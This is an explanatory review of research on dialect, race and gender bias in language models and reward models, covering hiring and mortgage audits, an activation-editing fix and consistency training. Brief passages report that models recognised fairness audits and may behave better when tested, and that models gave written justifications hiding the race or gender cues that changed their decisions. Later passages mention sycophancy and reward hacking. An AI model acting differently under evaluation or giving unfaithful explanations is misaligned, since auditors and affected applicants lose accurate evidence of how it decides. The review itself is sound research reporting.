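African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation, which people who do not speak it often treat as mistakes. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how 17 reward models score it. They took 1,843 benchmark examples, each with a prompt, a better reply and a worse reply, and translated them into African American English with software that applies its grammar and pronunciation rules. For instance, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

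All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often in the translated examples. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, with a maximum of 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in African American English it gave the higher score to a reply that revealed the PIN.

All 17 models also scored standard English replies above the same replies translated into African American English, even when the prompt was in that dialect. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer in standard English, even to users who write in another dialect. Some users may prefer standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

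The translations may exaggerate the preference, since speakers had rated some of the software's earlier output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. That test also had a weakness, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models do not normally score.

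A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found no uniform penalty. Elle gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answers for both versions. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the subject. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. These results are compatible with the earlier study, because Elle varied the dialect of the question and not of the reply, but they make it less likely that reward models penalize African American English in general.

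The disadvantage was more consistent in pretrained models. All nine that Elle tested had a higher loss on the African American English versions of the problems. The average gap of 0.56 means that they typically assigned about 43% less probability to the actual next word or fragment. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still reasoned less accurately about problems in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models gave standard English continuations a higher probability even when the preceding text was in African American English.

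### Judging people by their dialect

Language models can also judge writers by their dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. This prejudice was covert, in that models could show it without showing the same hostility when a prompt named the racial group.

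Newer models show the same pattern. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets in African American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones than tweets in standard English. Asking a model to compare the two dialects directly made the bias worse.

Developers have had more success reducing openly stated stereotypes than less direct forms of bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models. On the two tests with the most direct questions about stereotypes, the models mostly answered "unknown" or "equal". The other eight, which include tests of hiring decisions and reference letters, still detected gender bias.

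### Hiring tests with realistic details

A test of hiring decisions can miss bias if it is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, changed only the signs of the applicant's race or gender, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about two percentage points in the four open models they tested.

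The researchers then added details that an employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, although the prompts still contained the instructions against discrimination. With details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

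Any gap that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed the statements, and they did not establish the cause.

Hiding names would not solve the problem, because models also responded to a correlated feature. When the researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

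Asking the three commercial models to reason step by step before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications. Karvonen and Marks also found no mention of either in the justifications for 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

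*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such hidden factors and applies it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Language models propose attributes that might matter and edit each application to add or remove them. A statistical test then checks whether the decisions change. An attribute counts as hidden if the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

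In hiring, the hidden preferences for women and for Black-associated names ranged from about 3 to 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher when an application mentioned a minority religion, but the model cited religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed. In many other cases, the reasoning did mention the attribute, even if only to dismiss it. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore catch some bias, but an explanation that shows no sign of bias is weak evidence that the decision was fair.

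### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed what the models compute. Each layer of a language model represents each word or fragment as a vector of numbers. Using a separate set of artificial scenarios, they calculated the average vector for text about each of two groups, such as Black and White people. They rescaled the difference between these averages to get a direction u of length 1. When the model reads a résumé, the edit moves each vector v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

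v′ = v − (u·v − b) u

If one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages −1, the edit sets every vector's value along that direction to the midpoint, 1. It does the same for gender, at every word and in every layer.

In the four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and always to less than 2.5, even when a college was the only clue to race. In settings without bias, the overall share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The cost to general ability, measured by a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, depended on the model:

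| Model | MMLU before editing | MMLU after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A simpler edit, which set the value along each direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The method resembles LEACE but lacks its guarantee. The groups' averages can still differ along other directions, so a probe might still identify an applicant's race. The evidence for the edit is that changing an applicant's apparent race or gender affected decisions much less afterward.

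Adversarial debiasing would require a developer to retrain a network with billions of parameters and keep the adversarial training stable. The edit does not change the weights, needs only a set of labelled examples to calculate the averages, and is easy to switch off. An adversary could in principle detect information that no single direction captures, although new probes have often found information that adversaries missed. Karvonen and Marks did not compare the two methods. Both require access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply either.

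Their tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and White men and women. Because the tests compared versions of the same résumé, they do not show whether an edited model would select real applicants, whose résumés differ, at equal rates from each group.

### Audits of newer hiring models

A larger audit suggests that the direction of hiring bias changed between generations of models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models matched applications for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted White-sounding names 2.1 points more often than Black-sounding ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names or men. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and ten of the 12 tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026,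 showed no significant gap in either comparison.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after pretraining caused the shift, but they did not test this, and only one of their models predates 2024. The preference for women also appears outside American job applications. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave female-named candidates slightly higher scores on average in a Japanese setting.

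Salary estimates can instead favor men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and found that every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in wording, for example describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the researchers kept the wording the same on a subset of résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

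*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that stereotypically masculine language in a job advertisement lowered six models' scores for female candidates.

The most recent models in these audits showed no clear racial or ethnic bias. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings leaned towards Black-named applicants by 0.05 points, about half the gap found in an earlier study of charitable aid.

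Models may behave better when they recognise such tests. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked about the request's purpose, they called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the quality of the applications. The models then identified a bias test only 2% of the time when they answered in their own words, and the rankings still showed no significant gap. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty for Black-named applicants of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking. For lending and triage, they could not rule out penalties of up to 0.13 and 0.23 places, compared with the 0.11 places gained by being listed first.

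These results come from short prompts without the company details that brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. Names were the only sign of race or gender, so the audit does not test whether the same models respond to dialect or neighbourhood.

### Neighbourhoods in mortgage decisions

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) directly tested how neighbourhood affected the decisions of four small open models, using 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations. They made a second version of each application that kept the applicant's finances but replaced the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. They compared denial rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods in five states, making 15 comparisons per model.

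| Model | Comparisons with significantly more denials in minority neighbourhoods | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 54.7% against 34.0% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 50.4% against 37.3% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 68.7% against 62.5% (Black, New York) |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 49.8% against 47.5% (Black, Illinois) |

Llama-3.1-8B also appears in the audit by Gao and colleagues, where it had the largest preference for Black-sounding names of any model. A model can thus favour Black applicants in one task and penalise Black neighbourhoods in another, so a hiring audit based on names is weak evidence of how the model will treat borrowers.

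Instructions against bias, including one to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, did not reliably narrow the mortgage gaps and sometimes widened them. Even when a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the version with the minority neighbourhood, which could leave an applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, a much stronger clue than a postcode. A lender could delete that figure, though other correlated features would remain. The neighbourhoods' incomes were only approximately matched. Real lenders had also rejected every application in the sample, so the gaps may differ among ordinary applicants.

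### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers, for example across several attempts at the same question or across different wordings. It needs few human labels, which makes it an attractive way to weaken shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether it weakens them in language models. The models were trained on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" was correlated with particular sentiment scores, then tested on reviews in which that correlation was reversed. A model that had learned the shortcut would score the new reviews incorrectly.

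They tried seven kinds of consistency training on such models. Five used the model's own outputs as new training labels, for instance by keeping the answer it was most confident in or asking it to revise a draft. The other two used pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. One method trained the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trained it to process both the same way internally.

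Overall, consistency training neither weakened nor strengthened the shortcut. Errors fell in 50% of 173 runs, as they would by chance. The five methods that used the model's own outputs changed the error rate by less than 4 percentage points on average. Matching answers lowered it by 13.2 points and matching internal processing raised it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically significant across 20 runs.

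The same methods had clearer effects on other faults. Sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer, usually grew and fell in only 25% of runs. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell in 63% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies between attempts.

A model cannot learn that "ambiance" is a poor guide to sentiment just by checking whether its answers agree with one another. If it relies on the word every time, its answers will agree and still be wrong. Pairs of reviews that differ only in that word could expose the error, but, as with group-robust training, someone would first have to know the shortcut.
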